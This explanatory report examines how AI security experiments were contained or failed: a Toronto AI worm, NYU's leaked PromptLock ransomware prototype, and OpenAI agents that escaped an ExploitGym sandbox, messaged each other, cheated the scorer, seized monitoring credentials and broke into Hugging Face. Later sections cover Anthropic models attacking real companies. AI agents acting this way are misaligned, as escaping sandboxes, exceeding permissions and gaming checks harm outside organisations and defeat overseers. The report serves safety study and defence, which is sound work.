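No escape occurred in 15 runs, but at the 95% confidence level that result can't rule out an escape chance as high as about 18% per run. Confidence in this sandbox therefore has to come mainly from its design, and depends on whether competent outsiders have examined that design.

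In one run, the team accidentally packaged the worm with a configuration file containing administrator passwords for FakeCorp. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its copies, which spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and a second wave followed. The damage stayed inside FakeCorp because the passwords were useless elsewhere, but the same two mistakes could have been disastrous outside a sandbox. The team excluded the run from its main results.

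Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review containment plans separately from a paper's scientific findings, against minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. A later and broader proposal, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), calls for an international body to standardise containment and record its failures. The 420 scientists who signed it in October, including Cito, who co-wrote the audit, also want laboratories to keep hacking-capable AI models off the internet by default until better methods exist.

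### Leaving out concealment

The team limited what the worm could do, because the sandbox would not make a stolen copy less harmful. They gave it no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and rejected improvements that would have made it harder to notice, except those needed to demonstrate the threat. The prototype therefore leaves traces that defenders could look for if someone released it unchanged, including unusual network connections and the same passwords turning up on machine after machine.

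This is capability-scoping, and it could fail in two ways. A skilled thief could add the missing features, and Guan and colleagues warn that the traces are specific to their prototype and may not appear in other AI worms. The agent might also add a missing feature itself. The team had deliberately left out persistence, the ability to survive attempts at removal, but in two runs the agent, unprompted, arranged for a copy to restart after someone stopped it. The team removed these arrangements when they appeared.

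An agent that writes code may add a missing feature itself, which weakens the usual argument that a missing feature is safer than a disabled one because somebody has to write it first. Leaving out concealment probably still helps, because the prototype did not try to hide and had no reason to. But the protection depends on the model's skill and its instructions as well as on what the programmers omitted, and a thief can replace both the model and the instructions.

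### Keeping back the code and the details

The sandbox also can't stop readers from building their own worm, so Guan and colleagues have not published the code, the agent's settings or the experimental data. Only the research team can use these, under the university's oversight, which denies criminals a finished worm. The team also left details out of the paper, including the model's name, parts of the agent's reasoning process and most of its tools, to slow down anyone who tries to rebuild the worm from the description.

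The team weighed each detail's value to an attacker against what other researchers would lose without it. The public version still contains the test results, the general design and the containment plan. The team also promised to release the test network so that others could evaluate defences on it.

A thief could steal the withheld code, and a competent team might replace the redacted parts with its own design, which better models would make easier. U of T Engineering News says that building such a worm still takes technical expertise, which suggests the omissions have some value for now.

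Withholding the model's identity and the details of the team's tools also makes the results harder to check. Sceptics can't repeat the experiment, and a failed attempt might only mean that their tools were worse. There is no public sign that anyone has independently reproduced the worm. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (Basckeira, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, published in May, in which models broke into remote computers and copied themselves there. A small model on one GPU succeeded 33% of the time. In October, *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reported experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable models. These are the closest related experiments, and they make the Toronto result more plausible, but they don't verify its numbers.

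### Vetted access, so far only a plan

Controlled access to the worm's code could solve part of this problem. Guan and colleagues say they are working with the university on a process for qualified researchers to request the code for defensive research. Applicants would be vetted and sign an agreement on how they may use it. Defenders could then test their products against the real worm, and independent teams could check the findings, without the code becoming public.

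The process does not appear to have opened. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported in June that the university had already established it, but the laboratory's page that month still described it as work in progress. Since then, there has been no public sign that it has launched or that any outside researcher has received the code. For now, the plan amounts to withholding the code completely, and the scientific benefit that would justify sharing it has not yet appeared.

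If it does open, every approval will add some risk. The university could approve the wrong person, or an honest recipient could lose control of a copy. If each of 50 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the code, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, and a single leak may be enough to spread the code everywhere. Recipients would also need their own sandboxes. The university could avoid much of this by having visitors run their experiments on its servers. Guan and colleagues haven't said whether approved researchers would receive a copy.

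### Why vendor safeguards don't reach the worm

Requests to a commercial AI model normally go to computers that its developer controls. An attacker who relies on such a model has to get past the developer's safeguards every time, and loses the service if the developer notices.

Almost none of this applies to a downloaded model. The requests never reach the developer, who therefore can't filter them or close the user's account. The model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but users who control the files can remove that training or work around it. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have, so better safeguards on a newer model won't stop a worm that carries an older one.

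The Toronto worm is also hard to stop because it runs its model on the victims' machines. If police arrested its author and seized the author's computers, the worm would keep running on the infected machines. Guan and colleagues gave it no access to commercial models, to show that it didn't need them. They conclude that even perfect safeguards at every AI company would be "structurally irrelevant" to halting it.

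That conclusion applies to this design, not every possible worm. A criminal might prefer a stronger commercial model for the difficult steps, where the vendor's controls would still be an obstacle. The experts and forecasters in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought such safeguards would mainly affect less skilled attackers. The survey had only 17 to 21 people in each round and predates the large improvements of 2026.

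The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before release, when it decides whether to publish the files. After that, protection depends on the owners of the machines that a worm might attack. They can install updates sooner and divide their networks so that one infected computer can't reach all the others. FakeCorp had no such divisions, and the team expects that even basic ones would greatly limit the worm. Papernot told U of T Engineering News that the solutions will involve making more open models available, along with more transparency from the companies that build the most powerful systems.

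### Whether the announcement helped attackers

No redaction could hide the paper's finding that the method works. Many experts had assumed that freely available models were too weak to drive a worm. A criminal who assumed the same now knows that these models can drive one, and roughly what size of model is enough.

The news that an AI worm works could persuade criminals to build one, even if the details are withheld. Suppose building one costs a criminal group 1 unit and a working worm would bring in 5. If the group sees a 10% chance of success, it expects to bring in 0.5, so it doesn't try. If the Toronto announcement raises its estimate to 60%, it expects 3 and goes ahead, without having seen any code. But if having to fill in the redacted parts raises the cost to 4, the group again stays away. Withholding details can therefore offset the effect of the announcement, but only while those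 details remain expensive to replace.

Papernot's team published anyway because they believed that others, including criminal and state hackers, were probably doing similar research, and that silence would leave only defenders uninformed. They also wanted to correct a public debate that had overlooked small models. On their website, Guan and colleagues write that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical". Before going public, the team consulted the university, shared the findings with Canadian science, security and defence bodies, and asked those bodies how to publish without helping attackers.

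This argument is strongest if serious attackers already knew of the result and the public did not. But if it was surprising enough that defenders had to hear it, it was presumably also news to some attackers. Criminals don't publish their work, so serious attackers may have known, but the team offers no public evidence of what criminals knew. Cheek (2026) sides with the team in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, calling the worm a confirmation and not a breakthrough. Attentive attackers could also have learned much of what they needed from Palisade's results, published a few weeks earlier.

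The benefit to defenders is just as hard to measure. The team's advice is mostly familiar. In Pinto (2026), *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, Papernot says we already know many of the steps, such as stronger authentication and better protection for critical systems. Defenders may still have needed a worm to get the money and attention to take those steps, and researchers who design ways to detect AI worms now have a description of how one behaves.

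On the available evidence, announcing the result while withholding the code seems reasonable. The model and other research pointing the same way were already public, so keeping quiet would have given defenders little extra time. The case for telling only those who could fix the problem would have been much stronger if the team had relied on a secret flaw that no one else was likely to find. But any head start helps only if defenders use it. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but didn't help build the worm, told reporters that the way forward was to give more people access to powerful AI so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

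## PromptLock, a laboratory prototype mistaken for criminal malware

The Toronto team has kept its worm's code private. Ten months before that project became public, researchers at New York University (NYU) also meant to keep an AI attack program in the laboratory, but they uploaded it to a malware-scanning site during testing. The security company ESET (2025) found it there in August 2025. Not knowing who had made it, ESET named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment).

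### A program that asks a model for its attack

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype in which a language model directs an extortion attack. They call it 3.0 because they see it as the third generation of ransomware. The first generation locked files, the second also stole them and threatened to publish them, and in the third a model makes the decisions and writes the code.

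Ordinary ransomware contains finished attack code, which antivirus software can be updated to recognise. The NYU program instead carries requests in plain English. It sends them to a language model, runs the short scripts that come back, and has the model check the results. The program surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, steals, encrypts or destroys them, and then writes a ransom note. Nobody directs it after launch. The model wrote different code from run to run, even for the same request.

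The experiment left out the beginning and end of a real attack. The team assumed an attacker had already got the program onto the victim's machine and that the machine could reach a language model. They did not study ransom negotiations or payment.

The team tested the prototype on a virtual personal computer, a virtual company server and a small physical computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They ran it ten times on each kind of machine, and for each run they planted ten sensitive files in a collection of 200 to 500. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

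| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Sensitive files identified, company server | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitive files identified, controller | 38% | 48% |
| Sensitive files identified, all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Chosen files attacked successfully, all machines | 90% | 96% |

Some news reports overstated the prototype's performance. WSN (2025), NYU's student newspaper, and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* both reported that the models identified 63 to 96% of sensitive files. In the paper, the models identified 63% and 69%, and 96% is the larger model's success rate in attacking files it had already chosen. If that rate also held for the planted files, the larger model successfully attacked about two-thirds of them.

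Some of the paper's figures also conflict. A separate table gives the larger model a perfect score on the controller for a task that supposedly required finding all ten files, but its identification rate there was 48%.

The larger model often refused to read the contents of private files, but the attack continued without that step and only the ransom note was worse. The smaller model refused nothing, but it wrote worse code and encrypted files correctly in only one of eight attacks that otherwise worked. Raz and colleagues note that such errors could occasionally make files unrecoverable, so a victim might pay and still lose them. The samples that ESET found used the smaller model.

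### What the ethics section promised

According to the ethics section, all experiments took place in "a controlled and isolated environment", and the setup fits that description. The program could use the internet only to reach the language model, which ran on the team's own server over a local network. It sent stolen files to a collection point on the machine that ran the experiment. Nothing in the public record suggests that the program ever escaped on its own.

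The section on disclosure adds that "no usable ransomware samples were released", which is harder to reconcile with what happened. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET's discovery led the researchers to announce their project earlier than planned. By then, at least one security company had samples. The statement may still be literally true, since NYU maintains that the program did not work outside the laboratory, but the paper never mentions the upload. An audit like Happe and Cito's, which scores what authors report, would have credited the team for its isolation and missed the upload.

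### A routine upload

Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that during final testing the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs. None of the major programs detected it. iTnews reported that the researchers had not clearly marked the file as academic work.

The service shares samples with security companies so that they can improve their products, and some paying customers can download them. Anton Cherepanov, who found PromptLock, said in an interview with his employer, ESET, that he reviews new uploads every day. CyberScoop dates his find to August 25, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) puts it on the morning of August 26, the day of the announcement. Cherepanov knew only that the upload had come from the United States.

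NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned PromptLock's true origin two days after its announcement. ESET published a correction on September 3.

ESET's announcement said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. CyberScoop reported the same judgement before anyone knew that NYU was involved. Cherepanov said that the program "does not pose a serious threat". He correctly judged how developed it was, though he didn't know who had written it. Raz's claim that the episode showed the prototype could deceive experts, and WSN's report that ESET had initially blamed hackers, therefore overstate the mistake.

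ESET's claim to have discovered the first AI-powered ransomware caused much of the alarm, because many people took it to mean that criminals were already using PromptLock. ESET still stands by its description of PromptLock as the "first known case" of AI-powered ransomware.

### Which limits went with the file

The sandbox couldn't stop a researcher with legitimate access from copying the file and sending it elsewhere. In the formula for expected harm, the chance of escape per run doesn't include this risk, because the file can leave without any run going wrong. Clean runs therefore provide no evidence about the risk, however many there are.

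| Protection | After the upload |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines and restricted network | Gone |
| Planted files in place of a victim's real ones | Gone |
| Dependence on a model server | Still there, but replaceable |
| No persistence, spread or advanced evasion | Still there, unless someone adds them |
| Withheld research material | Partly undone, because the file contained the prompts |

NYU's most reassuring claim is that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory, but the published accounts don't explain what would have stopped it. Most likely, it needed the team's model server. If so, the limit helped prevent accidents, much like the Toronto worm's launch permit, but a competent criminal could have overcome it, since anyone could download the model for free.

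The missing features were a more substantial limit. The prototype could not survive removal, spread to other machines or gain higher privileges, so running it by mistake would have endangered one computer and not a whole network. Raz and colleagues present these gaps as limitations of a prototype and say that its modular design leaves room for additions. The gaps acted as capability-scoping, even if the team hadn't intended them as a safeguard.

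Leaving out advanced evasion seems to have achieved less, since the major antivirus programs missed the file anyway. Cherepanov expected them to start detecting it. The scripts vary, but the program that requests them stays the same, so antivirus companies can learn to recognise it once they have a copy.

The samples also seemed to lack a working function for destroying data. The Tom's Hardware article *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* described this as natural for a controlled experiment. But the paper reports that the function succeeded in 95% of its tests, so the team may have uploaded an earlier version.

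The upload also weakened the team's effort to withhold material. Raz told CyberScoop that they were keeping scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour private because attackers might use them. But Cherepanov could read the prompts in the file he found. The prompts in a program of this kind set out the plan of the attack, so anyone with the file can read that plan.

The paper then printed shortened versions of the prompts along with samples of the generated code. That counts as a release under Happe and Cito's rule, so the NYU team released part of its method deliberately and more of it by accident.

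### A labelling mistake or a release

On a charitable reading, the team forgot to label its prototype. VirusTotal exists for testing suspicious files, most people watching it are defenders, and no victim is known. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident, meaning the program could plausibly cause harm but had not done so.

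The upload also helped defenders by showing that existing products missed this type of program, which companies could then start to detect. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, for example, is a collection of detection material for PromptLock. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences, and said the coverage became widespread because of reports that the program was in the wild.

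A label would have prevented the false alarm, but it would not have kept the file in the laboratory, and NYU has no public list of who obtained it. For anyone relying on a sandbox, the file's release matters more than the confusion about authorship. The sandbox contained the prototype until the team copied the file out. After that, the public's safety depended on the prototype's own weaknesses and the good intentions of whoever had it. If the program had been able to spread, the same routine step might have done much more harm.

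The researchers could have run the test more safely by installing several antivirus products inside their sandbox and blocking them from sending samples to their makers. This would have taken longer, and some products detect less when they are offline. They could also have given the file privately to a few antivirus companies and explained what it was. Either option would have covered fewer products than VirusTotal, but the researchers would have known who had the program.

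### Later attacks by criminals

No public report documents criminals using PromptLock or any other ransomware whose file contains requests for a model to write the attack. In November 2025, Google still listed PromptLock as experimental.

The most similar malware in real use, PromptSteal, predates the upload of NYU's file to VirusTotal. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Russian military hackers used it against Ukrainian organisations and that Ukraine's government discovered it in July 2025. Like PromptLock, PromptSteal queries a language model while it runs, but it steals data and does not demand a ransom. At least one group of state hackers therefore already had the central idea, which reduces the harm that the leak could have added.

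Criminals have mostly taken a different approach from PromptLock's, using an AI agent to carry out the break-in. By August 2025, Anthropic had caught a criminal using its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. Anthropic closed the accounts involved.

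In July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented case of agentic ransomware. An AI agent broke into an organisation's servers, encrypted its configuration data and deleted databases. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the data. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second campaign later that month.

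The division of labour is not always so clear. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu concluded that a person and a model had probably shared the work in a September 2026 attack on British schools. He inferred this largely from the commands and their timing, since he had no access to the attacker's machine and couldn't tell which model was involved.

All three attacks worked differently from PromptLock. Tom's Hardware predicted in 2025 that the NYU study would inspire criminals to try something similar. Some criminals may have taken the general idea from it, which would be very hard to trace, but no published evidence links any of these attacks to the study or the leaked file.

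## OpenAI's models break out and reach Hugging Face

PromptLock left its laboratory because someone uploaded it, and it has no known victims. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI without human help and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't released anything, so all the harm came from the experiment itself, the stage at which a sandbox is supposed to protect outsiders.

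OpenAI published the most detailed account, a technical report, on August 26. Hugging Face published two accounts in July, and the companies agree on the main events.

### A test that needed the safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a software flaw and write an attack that exploits it. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to learn what the model could do if misused and which safeguards it will need.

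To measure what its models could do, OpenAI used versions that refused less and switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. Otherwise, a model could score low because it refused to write attacks or a filter blocked them, even if it was able to write them.

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI had barred the test machines from the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave the machines a shared internal service that fetched packages from the public internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service.

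The Toronto team's imitation internet avoided this risk because it had no live connection for the worm to take over. OpenAI's setup gave agents access to far more software, but it also relied on package-management software to help isolate a hacking test.

The shared service also broke the isolation between runs. Agents that were supposed to work alone discovered that they could leave messages for one another on it, and they exchanged discoveries, passwords and requests for help.

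### From the first signs to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | During a training run, an agent tries and fails to reach the internet through the package service |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the package service |
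| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and responders find the takeover |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after a rebuild |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
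| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The problem began in training, weeks before the test that led to the break-in, when OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks that they could not complete without files from the internet. The agents looked for another way to get the files, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

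Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company yet knew where the attacker had come from. By the time OpenAI worked it out, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

In its first public post, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did make the connection to Hugging Face, but its investigation started with an alert about OpenAI's own network, which came six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

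### The harm to Hugging Face

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's public service and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together, and collected passwords and keys for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calculates that they went from running code on one server to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

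Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. According to the company's summary of that reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed only five customer datasets. All five seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers.

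This narrow aim limited the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. An attacker with the same access and a different purpose might have altered some of them. The agents did change one private code repository, but Hugging Face never put the change into use.

Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators. It did much of its analysis with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

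The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered with passwords or keys already exposed online. The agents used two of those accounts to further the attack and only read data in the other two.

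### The harm inside OpenAI

After leaving Hugging Face, the agents also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents had therefore reached part of the equipment meant to detect them, which the Toronto team's containment rule was intended to prevent.

The agents also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and shut 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster. It says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

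The July 19 intrusion also involved agents running a different model. They found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. An escaped agent can leave things behind that make the next escape easier, so stopping its run doesn't make the environment safe again.

### Which model was mainly responsible

In its July 21 post, OpenAI blamed "a combination of OpenAI models". It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and described the other model as an even more capable pre-release one. Readers could easily have concluded that a product on sale had done much of the hacking and that a stronger one would soon be released.

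Both impressions were wrong. A week later, OpenAI explained that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The August report showed that the prototype had driven most of the attack. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents.

Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and support the correction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

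That share still matters because the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could at least reproduce an attack that the prototype had developed when its safeguards were reduced. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent did this and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

OpenAI also said in July that no model planned for release took part in exploiting Hugging Face, and it still says so. But the model that regained access to OpenAI's systems on July 19 belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next major release. OpenAI stresses that the two models had different final training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.

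### Tasks that no model had solved

None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym's creators have suggested, and others may be very hard. Either way, the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to find the upper limit of their ability. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the message board, but the effect of reasoning time is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to continue.

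The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the flag by cheating. After reading ExploitGym's public documentation, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that helped produce the prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models responding to hard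 tasks with strategies their developers never wanted.

Some agents refused to take part in the hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped to consider that Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO". The attack needed only some of the agents to continue, so good behavior gives outsiders little protection if it varies this much between copies.

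Removing the unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the motive but made the test less useful, because a task that no earlier model has solved is the best way to discover that a new one can do more. A remedy that would weaken the test less is to give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

### Isolation as the only protection

When a customer uses a commercial model, several safeguards protect the public. The model may refuse a request, filters may block it, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and another model may review risky actions. OpenAI removed or left out all of these for the test, so isolation was the only protection for third parties.

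The other safeguards used in this field did not help. OpenAI had withheld the prototype from release and let only a small number of staff use it, but restricting who can use a model does not stop the model itself from breaking into other systems. Capability-scoping could not be used because the test was meant to measure everything the model could do. Tests that measure a model's abilities more fully therefore depend more on the sandbox.

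OpenAI later built a new test to measure how much the missing protections mattered. The test measures how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and OpenAI ran it with and without the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. These protections could reduce the rate of attempts more than 100-fold, though the company calls the experiments preliminary.

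Even a drop of that size may not prevent an escape when there are many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of runs would lead to an escape. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 7 and July 13. With 1,200 independent runs, at least one escape is virtually certain. If the rate falls 100-fold, to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape is still about 11%.

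Communication between agents makes this worse. If each agent had to find its own way out, the average number of escaped runs at the lower rate would be 0.12. But about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack after a few had opened the way. If any escape lets 700 agents out, the average rises to about 79. The formula for expected harm treats runs as separate events, so a laboratory can rely on it only if it has kept them separate.

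Filters against hacking would have made ExploitGym pointless, but not all the missing protections would have interfered with the test. An instruction to stay within the assigned task might lower the scores a little while leaving the agent free to attack its intended target. A monitor that only reads the agent's work needn't affect the scores at all.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents moved quickly once inside, so a day's warning could have been decisive.

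That estimate may be generous. OpenAI made it in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour it was investigating, so the monitors in use in early July might have done less well. An alarm also helps only if someone responds to it, and when a different tool raised one on June 27, the run continued.

### Other failures of ordinary sandboxes

Other sandboxes have failed too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox after testers asked it to try. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that, a day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the company had described another pre-release model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a September experiment by the security company Trail of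 Bits in which an agent broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, but not out of a stripped-down one built for security.

After the Trail of Bits result, "use a virtual machine" is no longer specific enough advice. A general-purpose virtual machine supports displays, old devices and other features that a test doesn't need, and each gives an agent more to attack. AISI has recommended virtual machines over containers for high-risk tests, and Anthropic's engineers found their hypervisor dependable. Both may still be right about well-chosen designs.

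These cases also weaken the Toronto team's argument that its worm could have escaped only through zero-days. That argument was reassuring for a small model from 2025, but OpenAI's agents found and used several zero-days within weeks. A laboratory testing a model comparable to OpenAI's therefore has to assume that some part of its sandbox will fail.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, shut down the prototype and locked away its files. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the August report appeared.

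OpenAI based its new isolation rules on the assumption that any single part can fail. High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions. OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that tests share. High-risk tests can use only stored copies of internet material, an approach close to the Toronto team's. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly and look for gaps.

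OpenAI now requires monitoring for any test or reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. This may reduce escape attempts, but no training sets a hard limit on what a model can do.

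### Why so little was watching

Tightening the sandbox would leave open the question of why OpenAI tested such a capable and persistent model with so little oversight. One reader of *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) asked where the human supervisors had been for eight weeks.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A month later, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and let it continue. On July 5, responders found that test agents had taken over the package service, and they fixed the flaw the agents had used. The tests restarted two days later, still without the chain-of-thought monitors, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

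In OpenAI's defence, the people who handled the July crash apparently didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the takeover as a fault in internal infrastructure, repaired it and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. No AI agents were known to have attacked another company in this way during a test. But agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, and that alone was reason to doubt the sandbox. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

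The new monitoring rules address part of the objection. Under the 30-minute rule, an unexplained alert now leads to a pause, whereas in June the run continued. It is less clear who decided that the prototype could run without the usual monitors, and whether anyone weighed the risk to outsiders. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

Outsiders haven't been able to settle this either. Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research studied only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Their review did not cover the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Before the review was finished, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, The Decoder reported.

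Legal pressure may produce more answers. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. By then, other organisations had started checking their own past tests for similar breaches.

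## Tests left open to the internet at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to reach the internet. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both disclosed tests in which agents had targeted outsiders without breaking any barrier, because the test machines were online from the start. Anthropic had thought its machines were offline, while AISI had connected its own on purpose.

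### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By July 24, staff had found three incidents in which a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

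All three took place in environments built by Irregular, Dan Lahav's AI security company, which tests models for several developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually online, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed until the review.

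Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on its commercial models, as is usual in such tests. The models kept their safety training, so the safety of outsiders depended on the judgement of an agent that had been told to hack something.

### What happened to the outsiders

The July report gave a first account of the damage. On September 9, Anthropic (2026) corrected and extended that account in an assessment that added a fourth incident.

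| Model | How it strayed from the exercise | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target and couldn't quit | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one | Took passwords and user data, and deleted an account | Lost access to the company's system |
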